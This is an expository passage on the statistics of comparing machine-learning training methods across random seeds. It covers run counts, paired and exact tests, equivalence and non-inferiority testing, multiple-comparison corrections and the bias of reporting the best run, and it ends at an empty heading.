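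Underestimating the standard deviation can also lead to planning too few runs. In one example from Colas and colleagues, detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs per method. If a five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, the same calculation gives 7 runs, which would detect the difference only about half the time. About one in six five-run pilots underestimates it by at least that much. Colas and colleagues therefore advise using at least 20 pilot runs and training more runs than the calculation requires.

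*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) evaluates six statistical tests on simulated scores from several distributions. When the methods truly differed by one standard deviation and scores followed a bell curve, Welch's test detected the difference 12% of the time with three runs per method, 27% with five, 55% with ten and 86% with twenty.

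The false-positive rate rose to about 10% when one method had a skewed distribution, and more runs didn't fix this. Rank tests, which use only the order of the scores and are often recommended for skewed data, did worse when one method's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetric. Their false-positive rate kept rising with the number of runs. A rank test can correctly detect that two distributions have different shapes even when their centers are equal, so a significant result doesn't always mean that one method has the better average or median. Under shift, one method may fail occasionally while the other doesn't, so researchers should plot the individual scores before choosing a test.

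### When sharing seeds helps

Many researchers train both methods with the same list of seeds and analyze the difference for each seed. If the paired scores have correlation r, the variance of a difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − r), and the number of runs falls with it:

n ≈ 15.7σ²(1 − r)/d²

If r = 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. If r = 0, pairing widens the interval, because n differences have only n − 1 degrees of freedom, while two separate groups have 2(n − 1). With three runs per method, the t multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30, so pairing narrows the interval only if r is above roughly 0.6. With ten runs per method, r only has to be above about 0.14. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing whenever in doubt, which is reasonable for their larger experiments but not for three runs.

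Giving two programs the same seed does not guarantee that they share any randomness. Krishnamachari warns that if two methods draw from one random-number generator at different rates, they soon receive different data. Researchers can avoid this by generating the shared part, such as the data order, once per seed and replaying it for both methods, while giving each method a separate generator for its own random choices. Networks with different architectures can share a data order, but their initial weights don't correspond. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) compares four training methods that share both initial weights and data order, because its program sets the seed before creating either.

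Even truly shared randomness may have little lasting effect. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit of the initial weights produces nearly the full spread between runs, so two methods that start identically can soon diverge. In Dodge and colleagues' BERT experiments, the main effects of initial weights and data order together accounted for about 16% of the variance. If those effects carried over from one method to another, r would be about 0.16, and pairing would save about one run in six. Knopov and Shvai found no gain from pairing when they compared two training methods with two seeds each. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.878 when the runs shared a seed and 0.876 when they didn't.

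Pairing runs helps when the two methods share something that still affects the results after training, such as a pretrained model. Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in 25 pretrained BERT models before and after further training on text with swapped pronouns. The scores overlapped, ranging from 0.1 to 0.7 before and from 0.0 to 0.4 after. But bias fell in most individual models, and a paired analysis gave strong evidence that the average fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001).

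A shared data order can also be enough when its effect is large. In Ginjala and colleagues' nine speech models, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups. This implies a correlation of about 0.9 between models that share a seed, which would make a paired comparison of compression levels about ten times as efficient as an unpaired one. That estimate comes from only three seeds, and the seed effects were much weaker for age and gender.

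### Exact tests with three to five runs

A *permutation test* doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. If two methods produce the same distribution of scores, the labels A and B are interchangeable. The test reassigns the labels in every possible way, and p is the fraction of labelings that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to choose the three scores labeled A. Even if every A run beats every B run, swapping the two labels gives an equally large difference, so p can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. The Mann–Whitney test, the usual rank test for two separate groups, has the same limit.

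For paired runs, the test reverses the signs of the differences instead. With n pairs, there are 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ. The table gives the limits for two-sided tests.

| Runs per method | Unpaired permutation or rank test | Paired sign-flip or sign test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

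With three runs, no difference is large enough to be significant in either kind of test. Even five paired runs can't produce a p-value of 0.05. A t-test can, because it assumes a bell curve and so can use the size of the differences relative to the spread. Three runs are too few to check that assumption.

In simulations by Colas and colleagues (2019), the Mann–Whitney test never detected a difference with three runs per method. Their permutation test sometimes did, which should be impossible for an exact test and may reflect how their program handled ties. They advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs. That is too strict for an exact permutation test, which keeps false positives at or below 5% with any number of runs, as long as equally good methods also have the same distribution of scores. If one method is more variable, that guarantee fails, and Welch's test is usually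 the better choice.

### Resampling runs and test examples

A bootstrap comparison resamples each method's runs and counts a result as significant if the middle 95% of the resampled differences excludes zero. In the 2019 simulations, this produced far too many false positives unless each method had more than about 40 runs. With five runs, it appeared to detect small differences twice as often as a t-test only because its criterion for significance was too lenient.

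Pairing runs by seed does not make a simple bootstrap interval reliable when there are only a few pairs. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a bootstrap protocol for about three per-seed differences. A simple bootstrap interval from three values misses the true average about 25% of the time, so a researcher who relied on it alone would wrongly find a difference between equally good methods about that often.

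The *Multi-Bootstrap*, which Sellam and colleagues designed for their 25 BERT models, resamples both runs and test examples. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a new set of runs with repeats. In a paired design, use the same seeds for both methods. In an unpaired design, draw each method's runs separately.
2. Draw a new set of test examples with repeats, and use it for both methods.
3. Calculate each method's average score over the drawn runs and examples, and record the difference.

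The share of resampling rounds in which the supposedly better method does worse is a one-sided p-value. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the researcher averages over those runs before resampling the pretrained models. If a published model in the comparison has only one run, the procedure treats that model as fixed, so the result can't be used to predict how a retrained version would score.

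Sellam and colleagues' comparison of further training with training from scratch was inconclusive mainly because it used too few test occupations. Adding occupations could have settled the question, while adding runs would have helped little. The Multi-Bootstrap works best with many runs, since with three or five it has the same weakness as any other bootstrap.

### The probability of outperforming

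Bouthillier and colleagues propose measuring P(A>B), the probability that training once with method A gives a better model than training once with method B. An average difference alone doesn't show this. The probability is 0.5 for equally good methods, and they suggest treating an improvement as meaningful if P(A>B) reaches 0.75. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 0.75 corresponds to a difference in mean score of 0.95 standard deviations.

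They calculate the number of runs with a formula that Noether published in 1987 for the Mann–Whitney test. With n runs of each method, the researcher compares every A run with every B run and records the share of comparisons that A wins. For equally good methods, this share has a variance of about 1/(6n), so its standard error is 1/√(6n). Bouthillier and colleagues accept a 5% chance of a false positive in a one-sided test and want 95% power, which makes both z values 1.645. The gap between 0.75 and 0.5 must therefore equal 3.29 standard errors:

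0.25 = 3.29/√(6n), so n = 3.29²/(6 × 0.25²) = 28.9

Rounding up gives 29 runs of each method, or 58 in total. Much of that number comes from requiring 95% power. With a two-sided test and 80% power, 21 runs of each method would be enough. The formula also assumes that the researcher compares all pairs of runs. Bouthillier and colleagues' estimate compares each run only with its matched partner, so it would need about 38 pairs, unless sharing randomness within each pair makes the wins more consistent.

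One rule for comparing two training methods accepts method A if the confidence interval for P(A>B) lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. An interval from 0.55 to 0.80 would pass, so passing doesn't establish that the true probability is at least 0.75.

They tested the rule in simulations based on the variances from their five tasks. They compared it with training each method once and accepting A if it leads by about two standard deviations, a typical published improvement. This single-run comparison accepted A in about 10% of cases in which it was no better, and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold reduced false positives to below 5% but missed about 90% of meaningful improvements, because real improvements smaller than the threshold still failed, however precise the average. The rule based on P(A>B), also with 50 runs, had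 about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

The probability of outperforming, P(A>B), does not account for the size of wins and losses, which can be a serious problem under shift. Suppose A beats B by 1 point in 80% of comparisons and loses by 40 points in the other 20% because it fails. P(A>B) is 0.8, but A is worse by 7.2 points on average. A researcher who expects failures should also report the average difference and the failure rates.

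### A seed budget for fairness metrics

Ginjala and colleagues applied the same formula to the spread of their six speech-recognition runs to calculate how many seeds per configuration they would need to detect a difference of 0.5 in their metric with 80% power. The metric was the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among groups of speakers.

| Groups compared | Standard deviation across seeds | Seeds needed | Smallest notable difference between two single runs |
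|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.193 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Ethnicity | 0.278 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Accent | 1.219 | 94 | 3.38 |

The last column is 2.77 (1.96 × √2) times the standard deviation. Two runs of the same configuration would differ by more than this only about 5% of the time.

These counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude because the spread was estimated from only six runs. The true requirement for accent could be anywhere from about 40 to 560 seeds. Ginjala and colleagues say the figure of 94 means "more than anyone will train". The number of seeds needed also depends on the training data. When they increased the data from 460 to 960 hours, the requirement for ethnicity fell from five seeds to one, although estimating the spread would still take at least two.

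### Many shifts and many methods

Each additional test is another chance of a false positive. If we compare two equally good methods on twelve independent stress tests, each at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/12 = 0.0042, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% even if the tests are not independent.

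This takes about 75% more runs. The factor 15.7 in the formula becomes 27.5, so detecting a 0.2-point difference on sketches would take 46 runs per method instead of 26. The *Holm correction* is slightly less strict. It compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For large numbers of tests, Krishnamachari recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which has more power but allows a few false positives, limiting their expected share among the significant results.

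Correcting for multiple comparisons can lower the significance threshold below the smallest p-value an exact test can produce. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, uses paired sign-flip tests and applies the Holm correction within families of tests, one of which has 15 comparisons. The strongest result in that family must have a p-value of 0.0033 or less, which requires at least ten paired seeds.

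Correcting for multiple tests doesn't account for variation that the p-values leave out. Ginjala and colleagues tested whether audio compression affected seven fairness comparisons, and two effects remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, including a change of 0.27 in the ratio for gender. But the p-values accounted only for the choice of test recordings, and the seed budget shows that two single runs can differ by up to 0.53 on this ratio by chance.

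Choosing one main shift metric before training avoids much of the correction for multiple comparisons. The metric can be an average over several shifts, which usually varies less between runs than a single score. But an average can hide an interaction between method and test set, such as A being better in fog and B being better at night. To establish an interaction, the researcher has to test whether the difference between A and B in fog differs from the difference at night. A significant result in fog and a nonsignificant one at night are not enough, because the night result may have narrowly missed the threshold. If the runs' scores on the two shifts are uncorrelated and equally variable, the gap between the two differences has twice the variance of a single difference, so detecting an effect of the same size takes twice as many runs.

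More seeds also can't show whether a result extends to new test conditions. Reveron-Fonseca tested game-playing agents on 64 maps. Estimating the gap between two kinds of agent to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the estimate only needs to hold for those maps. It takes 178 if the estimate needs to hold for maps in general, and adding maps would then be more effective than adding seeds.

Testing on several benchmarks can provide broader evidence, but Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often use only three to five datasets. With five datasets, the smallest p-value a signed-rank test can produce is 0.063, the same as with five paired runs. Bouthillier and colleagues cite an alternative that accepts a method only if it improves on every dataset, with a correction for multiple tests. In competitions with hundreds of entries, they consider picking a single winner partly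 arbitrary, since another test set might have changed the ranking.

### Adding runs until the result is significant

Training more seeds and testing again after an almost significant result makes a false positive more likely, because each test can produce one. If two methods are equally good and a researcher tests after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs per method, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, the false-positive rate is about 14%. With no limit on the number of runs, the researcher would eventually find a significant difference between any two methods.

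The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance. Researchers can still use a pilot to estimate the spread, as long as the decision to continue doesn't depend on which method is ahead. A researcher who wants to be able to stop early can plan five equally spaced tests and require p below about 0.016 at each, which keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. The maximum number of runs then has to be about a quarter larger than the fixed number to keep 80% power.

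*Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) examines methods that flag inputs unlike the training data. Researchers often evaluate such methods by randomly splitting a dataset's classes into known and unknown ones, training a network on the known classes and checking whether the method can tell the two groups apart. They typically repeat this up to five times. Kirchheim and colleagues repeated it 1,000 times for each of five methods on several image datasets. They then drew five of these results per method at random, 10,000 times, and checked which method would have won each time.

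Three of the five methods had a substantial chance of coming first. On one dataset and metric, every method, including the simple baseline, came first more than 15% of the time. Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many repetitions it took for Welch's test to detect a significant difference between each pair of methods. Five or fewer repetitions were enough in only six cases, and for several pairs 1,000 were not enough.

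These counts come from testing until a result was significant, so some of the early differences may be false positives. All five methods can work with the same trained network, so comparing them on the same networks and class splits would probably have settled many rankings with fewer repetitions. Where 1,000 repetitions showed no significant difference, the true difference is probably small, since a test of that size has 80% power to detect a difference as small as an eighth of a standard deviation. Showing that two methods are practically equal, however, takes an equivalence test.

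## Runs needed to show that two methods are equally robust

Papers often report that two training methods perform equally well because two or three runs of each showed no significant difference. This is weak evidence of equality, because a test on so few runs also misses most real differences. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, Welch's test with three runs per method missed a true difference of one standard deviation 88% of the time. The mistake is also common in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports that investigated or claimed equivalence. Of these, 67% relied on a nonsignificant difference, and only 23% used a suitable test with a margin fixed in advance.

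Treating "no significant difference" as equality also makes a false finding of equality more likely when the experiment is noisier. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules for deciding whether an updated model may replace the current one. The first approves the update unless the data show an unacceptable loss, while the second requires evidence that the loss is acceptable. Suppose the update is worse by 0.20, the largest acceptable loss is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The first rule would approve the update 56% of the time, and the second 0.08% of the time. With twice the standard error, the first would approve it 81% of the time, and the second still less than 1%.

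### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test assumes that the methods differ until the data show otherwise. The researcher first fixes an *equivalence margin* δ, the difference below which the methods count as practically equal. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other. The *two one-sided tests* procedure (TOST) checks each direction separately and declares equivalence only if both conditions hold:

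(observed difference + δ)/standard error > t

(observed difference − δ)/standard error < −t

Here t is the multiplier for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The first condition rules out method A being worse than method B by δ or more, and the second rules out A being better by δ or more.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% error rate because the true difference can lie beyond only one of the two limits, so only one of the tests can wrongly reject.

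Suppose three runs of method A score 66, 69 and 72 on night photographs, and three runs of method B score 65, 68 and 71. The 1-point difference in averages is far from significant (p = 0.70), but its 90% confidence interval runs from −4.2 to 6.2 points, so the experiment doesn't establish equivalence within a margin of 3 points. If 30 runs of each method had the same averages and standard deviations, the interval would run from −0.3 to 2.3 points, which would establish equivalence.

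A difference can also be significant and still too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists four possible outcomes of testing for both difference and equivalence, and Knopov and Shvai found all four when they compared training settings on ordinary test data. They used small CIFAR-10 classifiers and the MultiBERTs models, with a margin of one accuracy point:

| Comparison | Pairs of runs | 90% interval (points) | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
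|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two optimizers | 10 | −0.80 to 0.77 | no | yes |
| MNLI, two learning rates | 25 | 0.28 to 0.52 | yes | yes |
| RTE, two learning rates | 25 | 7.4 to 12.3 | yes | no |
| RTE, one or two million pretraining steps | 5 | −1.3 to 9.4 | no | not established |

RTE, like MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, but its test set has only 277 examples. A significance test alone would not distinguish the first comparison from the last, although the last is compatible with a difference of 9 points. The first comparison needed most of its runs to establish equivalence. When Knopov and Shvai repeated the equivalence test on every subset of two, three or five of the ten pairs, it established equivalence in at most 7% of them.

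### The number of runs

For equivalence, power is the probability that the test declares two truly equal methods equivalent. Knopov and Shvai give this formula for the number of runs per method:

n ≥ 2τ²(z_{1−α} + z_{(1+power)/2})²/δ²

Here τ is the standard deviation of scores across runs, and the standard error of the difference is τ√(2/n). The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the observed difference, so the observed difference must lie between −δ and δ, at least 1.645 standard errors from each. If the true difference is zero, the observed one falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. δ must therefore be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, which gives about 17.1τ²/δ² runs per method. Detecting a difference of δ takes slightly fewer, 15.7τ²/δ².

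The formula came from a comparison that failed to establish equivalence. Knopov trained image classifiers that also learn to flag unfamiliar images, with two runs of a standard algorithm and two of a modified one. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images. The two algorithms' average scores, about 0.70 and 0.71, differed by 0.0056, which is within the margin of 0.01. But the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the allowed range of −0.01 to 0.01.

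The pooled standard deviation was 0.0080. In a simulation with that spread, two runs per method established equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical, so the experiment had almost no chance of success. For this standard deviation, the formula gives 11 runs per method, and a version with t multipliers, which are more accurate for small samples, gives 12. Halving the margin to 0.005 would raise the t-based figure to 45.

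Twelve runs are enough only if the methods are exactly equal. If they truly differ by the observed 0.0056, the nearer equivalence limit is 0.0044 away, and 12 runs would establish equivalence 36% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 42 runs per method. If the true difference is larger than the margin, more runs only make it clearer that the methods are not equivalent.

All these counts depend on a standard deviation estimated from four runs. If both methods vary equally, the 95% interval for that standard deviation corresponds to anywhere from 4 to about 430 runs per method. Knopov and Shvai describe the figure of 12 as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

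### Which spread to use

The number of runs varies enormously between tasks. For a margin of one accuracy point and 80% power, Knopov and Shvai calculated:

| Task | Standard deviation across runs (points) | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on MNLI | 0.21 | 3 |
| BERT on SST-2 (positive or negative sentences) | 0.49 | 5 |
| Small CIFAR-10 classifiers | 1.36 | 33 |
| BERT on RTE | 6.1 | 636 |

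The formula is unreliable below five runs, so they advise training at least five even on MNLI. On RTE, where fine-tuning is unstable, even a margin of 5 points requires 27 runs. They checked the formula by repeatedly drawing two groups of 33 runs from 1,000 CIFAR-10 runs of the same procedure. The test declared the groups equivalent 80% of the time, as planned. When they shifted one group's scores by exactly the margin, the test wrongly declared the groups equivalent close to 5% of the time.

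Distribution shift can increase the number of runs needed just as sharply. The accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on clean images and 2.4 on pixelated ones. If two methods both vary this much, five runs of each are plenty to show that their accuracy is equal to within a point on clean images, but showing this on pixelated images takes about 100 runs of each. A paper can therefore have good evidence that two methods are equally accurate on familiar data but almost none that they are equally robust.

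As in a test for a difference, the calculation should use the standard deviation of the observed scores on the test set that all runs share. Adding the binomial variance would make the experiment larger than necessary.

Removing test-set noise from the standard deviation makes the estimate of runs needed too low. Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs had an observed standard deviation of 0.149 points and a true one of 0.033. Showing that two methods are equal to within 0.1 points takes about 39 runs per method based on the observed figure, but only 2 based on the true one. Two runs are too few because the test compares observed scores, which still contain the noise.

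### Showing no loss of robustness

Someone who wants to adopt a cheaper training method usually doesn't mind if it turns out to be more robust. It only has to be not much worse. A *non-inferiority test* uses only the first of the two one-sided tests, and the method passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −δ. In the formula, 0.84 replaces 1.28, which gives

n ≥ 2τ²(z_{1−α} + z_{power})²/δ² ≈ 12.4τ²/δ²

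For pixelated images and a margin of 3 points, this takes 9 runs per method after the correction for small samples, compared with 12 for two-sided equivalence. Medical trials often use a stricter 2.5% level, which raises the factor to 15.7. *Fimasartan versus perindopril with and without diuretics*, the protocol for a blood-pressure drug trial, assumes a standard deviation of 13 mm Hg and a margin of 5 mm Hg, so it plans for 107 patients per group before allowing for dropouts.

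These counts assume that the methods are equally robust. *Through the looking glass* notes that the required sample is much smaller if the new option is slightly better. If the cheaper method is truly better by half the margin, it needs fewer than half as many runs. If it is worse by half the margin, it needs four times as many.

Non-inferiority tests can also be used to monitor one deployed model. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's unlabeled data is within a fixed margin of its accuracy on labeled test data. It estimates the unknown accuracy from signals such as the model's confidence, which may become misleading under shift. The test needs no retraining, and its result does not apply to other runs of the same training procedure.

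### Several shifts and occasional failures

Claiming that two methods are equally robust to fog, rain and darkness requires showing that they are equivalent on each, not just on average. In Knopov's experiment, the modified algorithm was better by 0.028 on one collection of unfamiliar images and worse by 0.012 on another, and both differences exceed the margin of 0.01.

This joint claim doesn't need a stricter significance level. If the methods differ by more than the margin in fog, we would accept the claim only if the fog test made an error, which happens at most 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to model updates that must not become worse for any group of data. In one simulation with 32 groups, a correct test approved a harmful update 2.6% of the time. A rule that rejected updates only for significant harm, with a correction for multiple tests, approved it 99.7%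 of the time because the correction made harm harder to detect.

A joint claim has lower power than a claim about one shift. If two methods are equal on five independent shifts and each test has 80% power, all five tests succeed only 33% of the time. Raising the joint power to 80% takes about 57% more runs.

Rare failures are more dangerous because they can make the test declare equivalence far too often. Suppose two methods score alike, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, except that one loses 40 points in 5% of its runs, so their true averages differ by 2 points. With five runs of each method, there is a 77% chance that none fails, and the test will then almost always declare the methods equivalent within 1 point, which makes its real error rate about 75% instead of 5%. Knopov and Shvai warn about such cases and advise looking at the individual scores first.

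### Planning from a pilot

A researcher who doesn't know the spread can estimate it from a small pilot and put that estimate into the formula. Knopov and Shvai tested this on the 1,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each simulated experiment began with five pilot runs per method, used the formula to set the size of the main experiment, and then drew fresh runs for the test. The runs for both methods came from the same procedure, so the correct conclusion was always equivalence. The table compares the results with those of a researcher who knew the spread from the start. Total runs are averages over both methods and include the pilot.

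| Standard deviation used | 1.73-point margin: success rate | Total runs | 1-point margin: success rate | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot estimate | 66% | 34 | 60% | 77 |
| Upper bound from the pilot | 80% | 50 | 78% | 121 |
| Known in advance | 79% | 24 | 80% | 66 |

With the plain estimate, two-thirds of the pilots led to main experiments that were too small. A variance estimated from few runs is more often too low than too high. In addition, 60% of these ten-run pilots included none of the collection's worst 5% of runs, which lowered their estimates further.

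The upper bound allows for a pilot that happened to underestimate the variance. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, give the formula, which the statistician Browne proposed:

upper bound = s² × k/χ²_{0.2,k}

Here s² is the pooled pilot variance, k is its degrees of freedom and χ²_{0.2,k} is the value that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom falls below 20% of the time. Two groups of five runs have 8 degrees of freedom, so the bound is 8/4.59 = 1.74 times the estimate, which makes the main experiment 74% larger. For these skewed scores, the bound exceeded the true variance only 61% of the time instead of 80%, which may be why the success rate at the 1-point margin stayed slightly below 80%.

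A larger pilot needs less of this padding: with ten runs per method, the factor falls to 1.40. Whitehead and colleagues looked for the pilot size that minimizes the combined size of the pilot and main trial. To detect a difference with 90% power in the main trial, they recommend a pilot of about 10 patients per group if the expected difference is 0.8 standard deviations and 25 if it is 0.2. Their advice is for tests of difference and allows for error in the estimated variance in a somewhat different way, but it suggests that five pilot runs are too few when the main experiment will be large.

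The simplest approach is to leave the pilot runs out of the final test. A researcher who includes them has to check separately that the error rate is still 5%, because the size of the experiment then depends on some of the data in the test.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. If a hospital sees 1,000 patients with tumors a year, a 2-point drop in the detection rate means 20 more missed tumors, and the hospital can judge whether lower training costs justify that. In Knopov's experiment, the modified algorithm was more complicated to use, and a gain of less than 0.01 seemed too small to justify the extra work. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should equal the smallest difference worth detecting. By that standard, a researcher who would publish a 1-point gain as an improvement can't treat a 2-point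 loss as negligible.

When researchers have no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that their budget lets them study reliably. This fallback makes the limits of a small experiment visible, but it also lets teams that can afford fewer runs call larger differences negligible. Knopov and Shvai don't use it, and treat the margin as a practical decision, not a statistical one.

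Whether methods count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained language models that send each word to a few specialized parts of the network, and compared five ways of choosing those parts with three seeds each. They declared all five equivalent within a margin of 1 point of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Their test resampled the validation text but not the runs. A t-test on the 15 published scores supports the same conclusion, because the standard deviation between runs averaged only 0.12 points. But the five variants' averages spanned 0.60 points, so the variants would not all have passed with a margin of half a point.

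Critics object that such margins are arbitrary. Tomek and colleagues answer that researchers can reasonably disagree about what matters, and that stating and justifying a margin lets others scrutinize the judgment. A margin fixed in advance can still be unreasonable. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe two trials of a blood thinner that met their planned margin of 2 percentage points. The US drug regulator's advisers later judged that margin too generous, and the regulator refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage. In another case, the regulator accepted a claim about inhaled insulin although the company had set no margin, because a standard one for insulins already existed. The statistical requirement is that the margin not depend on the results, since a researcher who widens it until the interval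 fits will always find equivalence.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose replacing the yes-or-no test with a report of the smallest margin that the data support. For a TOST at the 5% level, this is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. Critics reply that this approach always "establishes" equivalence at some margin, and that an identical second experiment would confirm that margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning respond that a bound on the difference is more useful to someone making a decision than a yes-or-no result at a margin that person may not accept.

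Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval beside a margin fixed in advance, which also lets readers apply a margin of their own. In Knopov's experiment, the interval for the difference between the two algorithms reached 0.043. A reader who can tolerate a difference of 0.05 can therefore treat the algorithms as interchangeable, but one who can tolerate only 0.01 would need more runs.

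## Reporting all runs or the best run

The calculations for averages, spreads and comparisons assume that the researcher counts every run. A researcher who reports only the best run gets a higher score by training more runs, so two equally good methods can look very different if one was trained more times.

### The expected best of n runs

If a single run scores at most x with probability F(x), the best of n independent runs scores at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ, because every run must score at most x. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is therefore well above the mean. The last two columns use the spreads of scores from Jordan's classifiers on sketches and from D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images.

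| Runs | Standard deviations above the mean | Sketches (points) | Pixelated images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.40 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.58 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.64 | 6.0 |

Suppose a team trains its own method 100 times and an equally good rival method 5 times, then compares the best run of each. On pixelated images, the team's method will lead by 3.2 points on average. Each of the 105 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the method with 100 runs wins 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of results.

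Picard trained a small CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 seeds for *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, at 30 seconds per run. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best seed reached 90.83% and the worst 89.01%, a gap that many computer-vision researchers would consider a significant improvement. Picking the best of far fewer runs also raises the reported accuracy. Picard fine-tuned three pretrained ImageNet models 50 times each, and the best runs were 0.20 to 0.26 points above average, close to the value in the table for their spread of 0.1 points. Most of this advantage probably comes from how well a run happens to suit the particular test images, since Jordan found that the best CIFAR-10 seeds lose their lead on new images from the same source.

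Few researchers search through seeds on purpose, but Picard argues that many do so by accident. Each small change to a method changes the random outcome of training, so ten useless changes amount to ten new seeds. Keeping the seed fixed doesn't prevent this, because even a one-bit change can lead to a different model. The major computer-vision conferences then receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers favor those with the highest scores.

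The scoring rule can also take a maximum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared two game-playing algorithms, DER and CURL. CURL's published result came from a protocol that involves taking a maximum, whereas researchers usually average the scores from the end of training. CURL had appeared to be the better algorithm, but under the same protocol DER scored far above CURL's published result.

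### Expected performance for a given budget

A researcher who reports the best run can at least show how the result depends on the number of tries. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to calculate this from runs that already exist. With B scores sorted from lowest (v₁) to highest (v_B),

expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

The term in brackets is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n random draws. The five invented runs score 52, 63, 69, 71 and 75 under distribution shift. Their mean is 66, and the expected best of two draws is 70.3.

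Which method performs better can depend on how many settings are tried for each. In one experiment, *Show Your Work* found that a simple logistic regression classified the sentiment of sentences better than a neural network when fewer than ten randomly chosen settings were tried for each, but the network did better with more. Matching the published score of a well-known question-answering model took about 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, and the model's original paper had not mentioned this effort.

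*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula's estimate is too low on average, because the formula allows the same run to be drawn twice. The paper's correction averages the best score over all sets of n different runs. For the invented runs, it gives 71.4 for two tries and 75 for five. The second figure is the highest observed score, so it is very uncertain. Bootstrap intervals don't solve this problem. With 50 runs, a nominal 95% interval for the expected best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time. A curve of expected best scores is more reliable when it stops at a number of tries well below the number of runs.

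Under distribution shift, the curve should show the shifted score of the run the researcher would actually choose. In a hypothetical example, an engineer who picks whichever of two runs has the higher in-distribution score gets an expected shifted score of 61.8, which is worse than picking at random.

### A ranking that reversed

In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) argue for comparing whole distributions of scores instead. They retrained two published systems that find names of people, places and organizations in text, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the system finds.

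| System | Published F1 | Seeds | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The first system had the higher published score, but in repeated runs the second had the higher median and the smaller spread. None of the 86 new runs of the first system reached its published score. The published score could have come from a lucky seed, or the original setup could have differed from the repetition.

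Choosing a run by its score on separate validation data didn't reliably help. For the second system, validation and test scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23. The run with the best validation score got 90.31 on the test, close to the bottom of the range, while the second best got 91.00.

### When choosing a run helps

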